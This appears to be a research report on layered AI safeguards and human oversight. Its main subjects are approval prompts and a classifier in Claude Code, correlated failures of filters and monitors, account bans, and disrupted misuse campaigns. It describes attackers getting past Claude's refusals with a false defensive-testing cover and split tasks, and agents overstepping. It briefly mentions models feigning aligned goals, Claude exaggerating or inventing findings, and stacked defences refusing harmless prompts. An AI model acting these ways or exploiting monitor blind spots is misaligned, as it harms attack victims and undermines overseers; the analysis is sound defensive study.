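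In a trial with 50 physicians, which Sánchez also reviews, doctors scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But some newer results are better. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy (2026)*, people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and those who questioned the model and checked its errors tended to gain more.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

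The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

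*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table also includes the detection rate from an earlier analysis of the trial.

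| | Standard screening | AI-supported screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms, and it cut radiologists' reading by 44%. The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues set out to show only that the rate was no more than 20% higher, and they did. The trial didn't measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone.

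Radiologists read the mammograms in both groups of MASAI, so the trial shows that AI improved their work but not whether radiologists improve on AI working alone. Another prospective study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI without a radiologist. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, which was close enough to count as non-inferior.

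Sánchez suggests that MASAI went so much better than the experiments on automation bias because a radiologist can check a marked area on an image by looking at it. Checking a complete diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. In MASAI, the AI and the radiologists also had different tasks. Experiments that divided the labour had better results in *AutoAnalysis* too, although that comparison can't show that the division caused them.

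Overseers of AI systems rarely have conditions as good as those in the screening study. Chatbot users can disguise what they are doing to get past a reviewer, which tumours can't do. Two years of follow-up also showed which tumours the screening had missed, whereas a reviewer who clears a suspicious chatbot user may never find out whether that was a mistake.

### Approval prompts for coding agents

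Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran most commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Such high rates don't prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

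To find out what people were missing, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Once in each session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that prompts work badly, since it was replacing them. But these factors don't easily explain the decline over the session, which is consistent with the approval fatigue developers described in interviews for *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*. They said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping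 reviews under time pressure.

Human review can fail for reasons other than fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, usually because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run, so even an alert user couldn't make a good decision from the prompt alone.

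Many Claude Code users had already opted out of some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off altogether.

### Replacing approvals with a classifier

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier to decide on most actions that used to need a person's approval. Reading files and editing them inside the project go ahead without a check. Riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which checks whether the user authorised them.

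The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to get an action approved. Like Anthropic's classifiers for chatbots, it has a quick first check that errs towards blocking and a slower one that reasons about whatever the first has flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user.

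Anthropic's first report gives error rates for both stages:

| | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms but nearly triples the misses on real cases. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't give permission to overwrite its history.

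In the August study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the 1,053 testers. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected only 6 that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but about 5% of those that auto mode missed, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

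The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work. In an outside test, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of this result.

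An independent stress test of an early version was much less favourable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, partly because many of those actions were file edits that never reached the classifier. That figure is a poor guide to the miss rate in ordinary work, but it shows how much a miss rate depends on the cases tested and on which actions a safeguard covers.

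Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August, while still recommending that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This seems sensible, because a classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a poor substitute for a careful expert, but the evidence suggests it is much better than a tired user.

### From approving to interrupting

Users who stop approving each action may still be watching. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

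Experienced users seem to move from checking every action to intervening when something looks wrong. This is probably a better use of their attention, since they can ignore routine commands and know what trouble looks like. But some of the change may just reflect people eventually changing a setting. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, notes that the default was to approve each action by hand.

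The interruption rate doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. A user might stop an agent for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as because it was slow or had misunderstood the task. A person also can't interrupt an action that takes a fraction of a second, so watching works best where someone can reverse the damage.

The agent must also be unable to prevent the interruption. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites official advice to run the off switch on a separate system that the agent can't access. It also describes intermediate responses, such as slowing an agent down or cutting off its access to sensitive files, and ways to undo a group of actions at once. Overseers will probably intervene sooner if they can pause an agent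 without losing hours of work.

### Investigating afterwards and deciding on release

People who see only one case at a time can't detect some faults. The Epic Sepsis Model, which was meant to warn hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was in use at hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, Sánchez reports, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false alarms. None of the doctors using the model had seen enough cases together to work this out.

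A second investigation examined an algorithm that chose patients for extra care and used past spending as a measure of illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm chose too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of chosen patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A nurse reviewing the algorithm's choices one by one would have had almost no chance of noticing this bias.

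In both cases investigators did what the people using the system could not, but only after the system had affected large numbers of patients. Anyone deciding whether to adopt the sepsis model could have asked for the same evaluation first. There is much less evidence on how well AI developers' staff investigate incidents or decide on releases, partly because companies keep most records of this work private.

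### The argument that oversight rules can do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Governments often justify using an algorithm for decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial by promising that a person will make the final decision. Green first objects that people can't reliably do what these policies require, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice.

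If that is right, the rule does harm. A promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system that the public would otherwise reject. When the system then makes a harmful mistake, the clerk or judge who failed to catch it gets the blame, although the agency chose the system and the vendor built it. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the evidence before the agency goes ahead.

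Claude Code's prompts fit the first part of this argument fairly well. For a long time, its default settings made users responsible for every command, but people in Anthropic's experiment refused only about one in seven dangerous commands. Doctors may face the blame that Green describes. Sánchez notes that a doctor could be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for ignoring a right one.

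Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is based on a more hopeful view. It requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, so that people can oversee them. According to the Singapore Consensus, overseers must be able to stop the system, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

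The case for such a law is that somebody must have the power to stop a machine going wrong, even if they don't always use it well. Otherwise, someone who notices an obvious mistake can do nothing about it. Green's objection is weakest against the right not to use a system at all, which is close to what he wants agencies to consider. It is much stronger against the clause on automation bias, because the doctors with 20 hours of training presumably knew that an AI could be wrong and still reasoned worse when it was wrong.

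The Singapore Consensus accepts much of the criticism of routine approvals. It says that people can't approve every step of a long task and that attackers may exploit approval fatigue. It recommends saving human decisions for defined points, based on how risky and reversible the action is, and relaxing the checks only as an agent proves reliable. This answers Green's complaint that people can't do the job, because it gives them a more manageable one. It does less to prevent misplaced blame, since a company could still choose those points badly and hold the reviewer responsible.

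### When oversight improves outcomes

People oversee AI best when they have a few important decisions to make and can understand what they are deciding. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were surely matters of taste, but people were clearly reading them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem (2026)* describes products that already ask for approval of a plan instead of each step. But an agent can depart from an approved plan, so something still has to check the steps, and a classifier is better suited to that than a person.

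The person also needs to have information the AI lacks or be better at some part of the task. For example, a user knows whether a folder matters, and a biologist can tell whether a protocol would work. The meta-analyses suggest that adding a reviewer with neither advantage will probably lower accuracy, so the reason for having one must be accountability or caution. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer might help reviewers keep their advantage. In Sánchez's description of well-judged reliance on AI in medicine, the doctor forms a view first and then treats the AI's answer as one more piece of evidence.

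Reviewers need enough time to check the system's work and the authority to reject it. A developer under pressure to finish, or a clerk who must justify every disagreement with the software, will soon learn to agree with it. Companies can find out whether this is happening by planting known bad cases among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many of them the reviewers catch. They can't find out from the approval rate, because careful and careless reviewers may both approve 97% of requests.

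Finally, people need practice at working without the AI. In four Polish clinics, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% during the three months afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not have caused the drop. But a company that relies on human reviewers as its backup should check regularly that they can still do the work alone.

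## What happens to error rates when the layers are combined?

If two layers each catch 90% of harmful cases and their misses are unrelated, together they catch either 99% or 81% of those cases, depending on how a developer connects them. If either layer can block a case, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it, which happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the second layer receives only the cases the first has flagged, both have to catch a harmful case, which happens 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

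Some layers can each stop a harmful request, such as an input classifier and a model with refusal training. Developers also use layers that depend on earlier ones. For example, a reviewer who reads only flagged conversations can't catch anything the software has missed. The numbers below are hypothetical unless they come from a named study.

### When any layer can block

Suppose three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, and any one of them can block a request. If their misses are independent, so that one filter's miss doesn't make another's more likely, the three together let through 0.1% of harmful requests (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

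Now suppose that a tenth of each filter's misses come from something that defeats all three at once, such as a language that none of them learned. Engineers call this the beta-factor model, where β is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If Q is each filter's miss rate, the three together miss:

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]³ = 0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 1.07%

The combined error rate is more than ten times what it would be if the filters failed independently, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. A fourth filter would reduce it only to 1.01%, and no number of extra filters could bring it below 1%. Halving every filter's error rate would reduce it to 0.51%. Halving β, the share of each filter's failures that come from the common cause, would reduce it to 0.59% without making any filter more accurate.

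The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group, never just two of the three. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, notes in a handbook for risk analysts that nuclear plants now typically use more detailed models. It still considers the beta factor useful when information about common causes is scarce, which is certainly the case for AI safeguards.

Letting any layer block a request also increases false alarms, because a harmless request has to get past every filter. If each of three filters wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, and no two flag the same ones, together they refuse 6%. If they all flag the same ones, they refuse only 2%. Filters that tend to make the same mistakes therefore refuse fewer harmless requests but let more harmful ones through.

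### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers argued about whether separately written programs fail independently long before AI safeguards existed. Some aircraft and railway systems ran two versions of a critical program, written by separate teams, and compared the results in the hope that the teams would make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

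Twenty-three of the programs gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. At these failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, even though the students hadn't copied each other. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

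The programs were short and most of the programmers had little work experience, so the exact ratio may not apply elsewhere. Still, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that when three of the programs voted, the result was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. But some groups of three did worse than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

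### Why separate work doesn't give independent failures

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee proposed a model that explains this result. Some inputs are harder than others, and any program is more likely to fail on a hard one. If one program fails, the input was probably hard, so another program is more likely to fail on it too, even if the programmers worked independently.

The same reasoning applies to two AI filters, A and B. Let a(x) be the chance that A misses a harmful request x, and b(x) the chance that B does. The averages of a(x) and b(x) over all harmful requests are the filters' overall miss rates, p_A and p_B. If the filters err independently on any given request, both miss it with probability a(x)b(x), so their joint miss rate is the average of a(x)b(x) over all harmful requests.

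The covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. It is the average of [a(x) − p_A] × [b(x) − p_B], which multiplies out to the average of a(x)b(x) minus p_A × p_B. Rearranging gives:

joint miss rate = p_A × p_B + covariance of a(x) and b(x)

For three filters, treat the first two as a single filter and use the formula again.

Suppose half of all harmful requests are easy to recognise and half are hard:

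| Requests | Missed by A | Missed by B | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard half | 19% | 19% | 3.61% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 1.81% |

Multiplying the two average miss rates gives 1%, but the filters actually let through 1.81%. The covariance accounts for the other 0.81 percentage points.

In the Eckhardt-Lee model, both versions come from the same development process, so the same inputs are hard for both. The covariance then equals the variance of difficulty across inputs, which can't be negative. The versions will therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally hard.

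*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods, which may tend to fail on different inputs. If filter B's strong and weak halves were the reverse of A's, only 0.19% of requests (0.01 × 0.19) would get past both. That is about a fifth of the rate expected if the filters failed independently.

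Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming such a result for a real system. Using different methods probably reduces overlap, but developers have to measure by how much. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 uses, they won't necessarily fail together only once in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at extremely low failure rates. Measuring the pair directly may also be impractical, because by the 3/n rule testers would need about three million attempts without a failure to support a rate of one in a million.

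### An attacker chooses the input

These rates are averages over some mixture of inputs, and an attacker doesn't have to use that mixture. Someone who sends only requests from the hard half of the table gets past both filters 3.61% of the time, twice the average rate.

In practice, an attacker's success rate can be far higher than the average joint miss rate of the layers. Suppose one harmful request in a million always gets past every layer and the rest never do. The joint miss rate is then one in a million, but an attacker who finds that request can reuse it and succeed every time. This average is therefore a better guide to an agent's accidental mistakes than to deliberate misuse.

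### Measurements on AI safeguards

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks missed the same harmful actions by AI agents. One check was a list of 174 text patterns that flagged dangerous commands. The others were language models that judged each action. Nobody was trying to fool the checks, so the results concern ordinary overlap and not attacks. This is how two of the pairs did on 560 harmful actions:

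| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second AI judge only halved the misses, while the text patterns cut them by almost 90%. Using judges from different companies didn't help much. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models missed many of the same actions, as did different versions of Claude.

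The text patterns are less effective than the table suggests. They missed 53% on actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which the list didn't cover well. An attacker who knew the patterns could avoid them altogether. The 1.3% comes from only seven actions, and Yang concludes only that the tests found no sign of shared failures, without claiming that they proved independence. On a harder set of commands from another research team, the patterns and the judges overlapped considerably more.

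Yang also added rules for cloud services to the pattern list. A developer testing the list alone would have counted this as progress, because the list's misses fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three AI judges had missed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put up to seven published defences around Vicuna-7B, a small and fairly old open-weight model, and searched for prompts that would get past them. Attacks succeeded on 74% of attempts against the model alone and still succeeded on 57% with six of the defences in place.

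Multiplying the six defences' individual break rates gives about 14%, so a developer who assumed that the defences fail independently would have badly underestimated the combined rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed also made a more careful prediction by counting only the harmful requests that had got past every defence when they attacked each one separately, but the resulting 47% was still too low. Most of the overlap in failures came from the requests themselves, since some were easy to get answered whatever the defence. Several defences also did almost nothing against this attack, so adding them helped little.

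The seventh defence, a classifier built on a larger model, was much stronger. It cut the break rate to 3% by itself, and all seven together cut it to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But the classifier alone left 26% of harmless prompts in the test unanswered, and the full set left 83% unanswered. The six extra layers added many refusals for no clear gain in security. Some of those refusals came from interactions between layers, since the full system refused 23 of 100 harmless prompts that no single layer had refused.

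These were mostly simple research defences, and commercial ones would probably do better. The classifier's strength also depended on the attack, since a different method with a much smaller budget got past it 19% of the time. A developer therefore can't drop the other layers just because one layer stopped a particular attack.

### Which layers are likely to fail together

A monitor may make the same mistakes as the model it checks if the two had similar training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. This was more common when the models came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate. If that pattern holds for safety judgements, then as models improve, their remaining mistakes may overlap more.

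A monitor built from the model it watches might therefore accept the same bad reasoning that led the model to act. Another company's model would probably be a better monitor, but Yang's results suggest that the two still wouldn't be independent. It is safest to assume that two language models reading the same text will miss many of the same problems.

Layers can also rely on the same information. If a monitor and a human reviewer both depend on the same incomplete log, neither will see what it leaves out. A reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict first may also repeat its mistake because of automation bias.

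Shared failures may also affect the methods developers use to train models in the first place. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven such methods and seven conditions that could make them fail. Three methods fit easily into current practice: rewarding answers that people rate highly, rewarding answers that another AI rates highly, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

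- AI abilities become very advanced or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early on to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general.
- Judging an answer turns out to be nearly as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training fails to carry over to new situations.

A developer who uses all three methods may therefore have much less protection than one would expect from the number. Dung and Mai think a better pair would be debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. In their analysis, at least one of the two would still work under each condition except the failure to carry over to new situations. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model, or that the two methods are compatible.

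This theoretical analysis is based on the two researchers' judgement, and they call it exploratory. It leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which they consider promising additions because they work so differently.

Layers are least likely to fail together when they rely on different evidence. Checking a customer's identity doesn't depend on how the customer words a request, and a sandbox can cut off an agent's network access whether or not a monitor identifies what the agent is doing. Anthropic applies the same principle to a lesser degree by pairing a probe with a text classifier. Even these layers can fail together, for example if an attacker steals an administrator's account and switches several of them off.

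### When people see only what software flags

Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second check keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. Human reviewers then recognise 80% of the harmful cases that reach them and mistake 2% of the harmless ones for harmful.

| Stage | Harmful cases left | Harmless cases left | Share that is harmful |
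|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Kept by the second check | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 72 | about 20 | 78% |

The two software stages each catch 95% of the harmful cases they see and the reviewers catch 80%, so the whole process catches only 72% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80). Adding another imperfect stage would lower that further. Even if both software stages caught everything, the reviewers would limit the total to 80%.

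The second check misses about five harmful cases, but without it the reviewers would have too many cases to read. At five minutes per case, they would need more than 8,300 hours to read everything the classifier flagged, but only about 91 hours to read what remained after the second check. If this were one day's traffic, and each reviewer could read cases for six hours a day, the company would need about 1,400 reviewers without the second check and 15 or 16 with it. Reviewers who saw one harmful case in every thousand would also be unlikely to keep recognising 80% of the harmful cases.

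Anthropic's auto mode, a real product, has the same trade-off. Its second check removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through.

Overlap between filters weakens them when either can block a request, but helps a little when both must agree. Filters that tend to miss the same cases also tend to catch the same cases. With the two filters in the earlier table, requiring both to agree catches 81.81% of harmful requests, instead of the 81% expected if their errors were independent. The same covariance adds 0.81 percentage points to the misses when either filter can block. Choosing very different filters is therefore a good idea when either can block, but less so when one only confirms the other's flags.

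Error rates also depend on when the system acts. If it blocks an answer as soon as the classifier flags it, it stops 95 of the 100 harmful answers but interrupts about 100,000 innocent conversations. If it waits for the second check, it stops 90 and interrupts about 1,000. Waiting for a person would stop 72, and other users would get no answer until the review was finished. A sensible compromise is to block after the second check and let reviewers decide what happens to the account.

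The company can recover some of the other 28 cases by looking for them in a different way, such as through reports from outsiders or an analysis of whole accounts. If this separate search found half of them, the total caught would rise from 72 to 86. The miss rates are multiplied together again here, because a case goes uncaught only if both searches miss it.

A published error rate can obscure how much the result depends on human reviewers. In Yang's tests, one AI judge sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if all 47 counted as caught and 9.8% if they all counted as missed. If reviewers recognised 80% of the 47 as harmful, the miss rate would be about 3.1%. Yang had no human reviewers to test. Yang also found that the choice of how to count actions sent to review changed five of the study's conclusions.

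### What bans add

Filters judge what someone sends, while a ban limits how often they can try. Suppose each attempt at misuse has a 1% chance of succeeding without a flag and a 10% chance of failing with one. In the other 89% of attempts, nothing happens. Without bans, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the company bans the account at the first flag, the attacker has to succeed before that happens. The attempts in which nothing happens don't affect who wins, so only the other two chances matter:

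0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 9%

This is a large improvement, and the filter itself hasn't changed. But an attacker with ten accounts gets ten such chances, and succeeds at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − 0.0909)¹⁰ ≈ 61%

An attacker with ten accounts does almost as well as one who faces no bans. Each account lasts about nine attempts on average, so ten allow about 91, close to the original 100. How much bans help therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to get another account. With these numbers, an attacker would need eight accounts for a better than even chance of success. Getting eight is easy if an account requires only an email address, and much harder if it requires a verified identity.

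A company couldn't reasonably ban people at the first flag from the classifier described earlier. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, an innocent person who had 1,000 conversations would have a 63% chance of losing their account. If the company banned only after the second check, the chance would fall to about 1%, and with human confirmation to about 0.02%. People who trigger more false alarms, such as chemists, would face a higher risk than these averages.

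That extra care reduces security only slightly. If the second check and the reviewers together confirm 76% of the attacker's flags (0.95 × 0.80), the chance of a ban on each attempt falls from 10% to 7.6%, and the attacker's chance of success per account rises from about 9% to 12%. Delay reduces security much more. If the ban came 20 attempts after the first flag, the attacker's chance would be about 26%. A company would therefore do better to review flags quickly than to aim at confirming every valid one.

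| Arrangement | Attacker's chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 attempts, no bans | 63% |
| One account, ban at the first flag | 9% |
| One account, ban at the first flag that reviewers confirm | 12% |
| One account, ban 20 attempts after the first flag | 26% |
| Ten accounts, each banned at its first flag | 61% |

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the attacker never improves. Real attackers learn from their failures, so later accounts may do better than earlier ones. They can also practise where nobody can ban them, as the STACK researchers did on a stand-in pipeline. If practice raised the chance of success on each attempt from 1% to 20%, while the chance of being flagged stayed at 10%, the attacker's first account would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding.

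## Do the combined measures stop misuse in deployed systems?

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for most of the work. It is one of the few misuse cases that outsiders can follow in some detail, from the safeguard that failed to how people responded.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

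The attackers chose the targets, and software they had built passed tasks to several copies of Claude at once. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. The attackers returned mainly to approve important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The attackers used human attention much as safety researchers advise honest users to, saving it for a few important decisions.

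Claude's refusal training failed first. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and it was taking part in defensive testing. Their software also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Companies pay people to attack their networks, so the story was plausible, and Claude had no obvious way to check whether the targets had agreed to a test.

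Monitoring eventually caught the group. Anthropic attributes this to how long the attack went on, which fits UK AISI's finding that long efforts to get past safeguards tend to get flagged. At its busiest, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could do by hand. But Anthropic hasn't said exactly what led to the detection, and a slower group might have gone unnoticed for longer.

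Anthropic's investigators then spent ten days establishing the extent of the campaign. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They used Claude to go through the enormous amount of data. A classifier could have triggered a ban by itself, but people had to work out which organisations were in danger and decide whom to tell. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began building a system to catch autonomous attacks earlier.

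By then the group had stolen login details and sensitive operational data. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, so the warnings may have mattered more than the bans.

The ten days cover only the investigation. Anthropic did not publish when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed. Even a short delay could have done harm, because in another of Anthropic's examples Claude needed only two to six hours to log in to a database, copy its contents and sort them by value as intelligence.

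A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because some targets probably had good defences of their own and the group may have barely started on others when Anthropic intervened. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers, who had to check its results because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but defenders can't rely on it, because better models will probably make fewer mistakes.

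### Two cases from the 2026 threat reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 ran one of them. According to The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026), the group used Claude to automate much of its phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving attackers access). This work included registering web addresses and setting up servers. Honest people ask for help with the same tasks every day, so a filter that checks one request at a time has little evidence of misuse.

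Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted, including government ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies and think tanks. The total covers organisations the group was only researching as well as live operations. This group, like GTG-1002, therefore got past the safeguards for long enough to attack at least one of its targets.

OpenAI faced a similar difficulty with a propaganda campaign, since asking a chatbot for a social media post is not harmful in itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Investigators started with some AI-generated posts, which led them to a website full of copied and misattributed academic work and to an index of national "sovereignty" that presented Russia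 favorably. OpenAI banned the accounts.

The campaign seems to have reached only small audiences. This is hardly evidence that OpenAI's safeguards worked, because the campaign had apparently failed to attract many readers while its accounts were still active.

In both cases, the companies relied on investigators who could connect many separate pieces of activity. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* traces investigators' leads to the company's detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Partners and public sources are especially valuable because they can reveal misuse that the company's monitoring has missed.

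### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT in June 2025. The software had worked as intended in this case, and people later questioned a human decision.

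O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what had happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning" of violence, OpenAI's threshold for a referral at the time.

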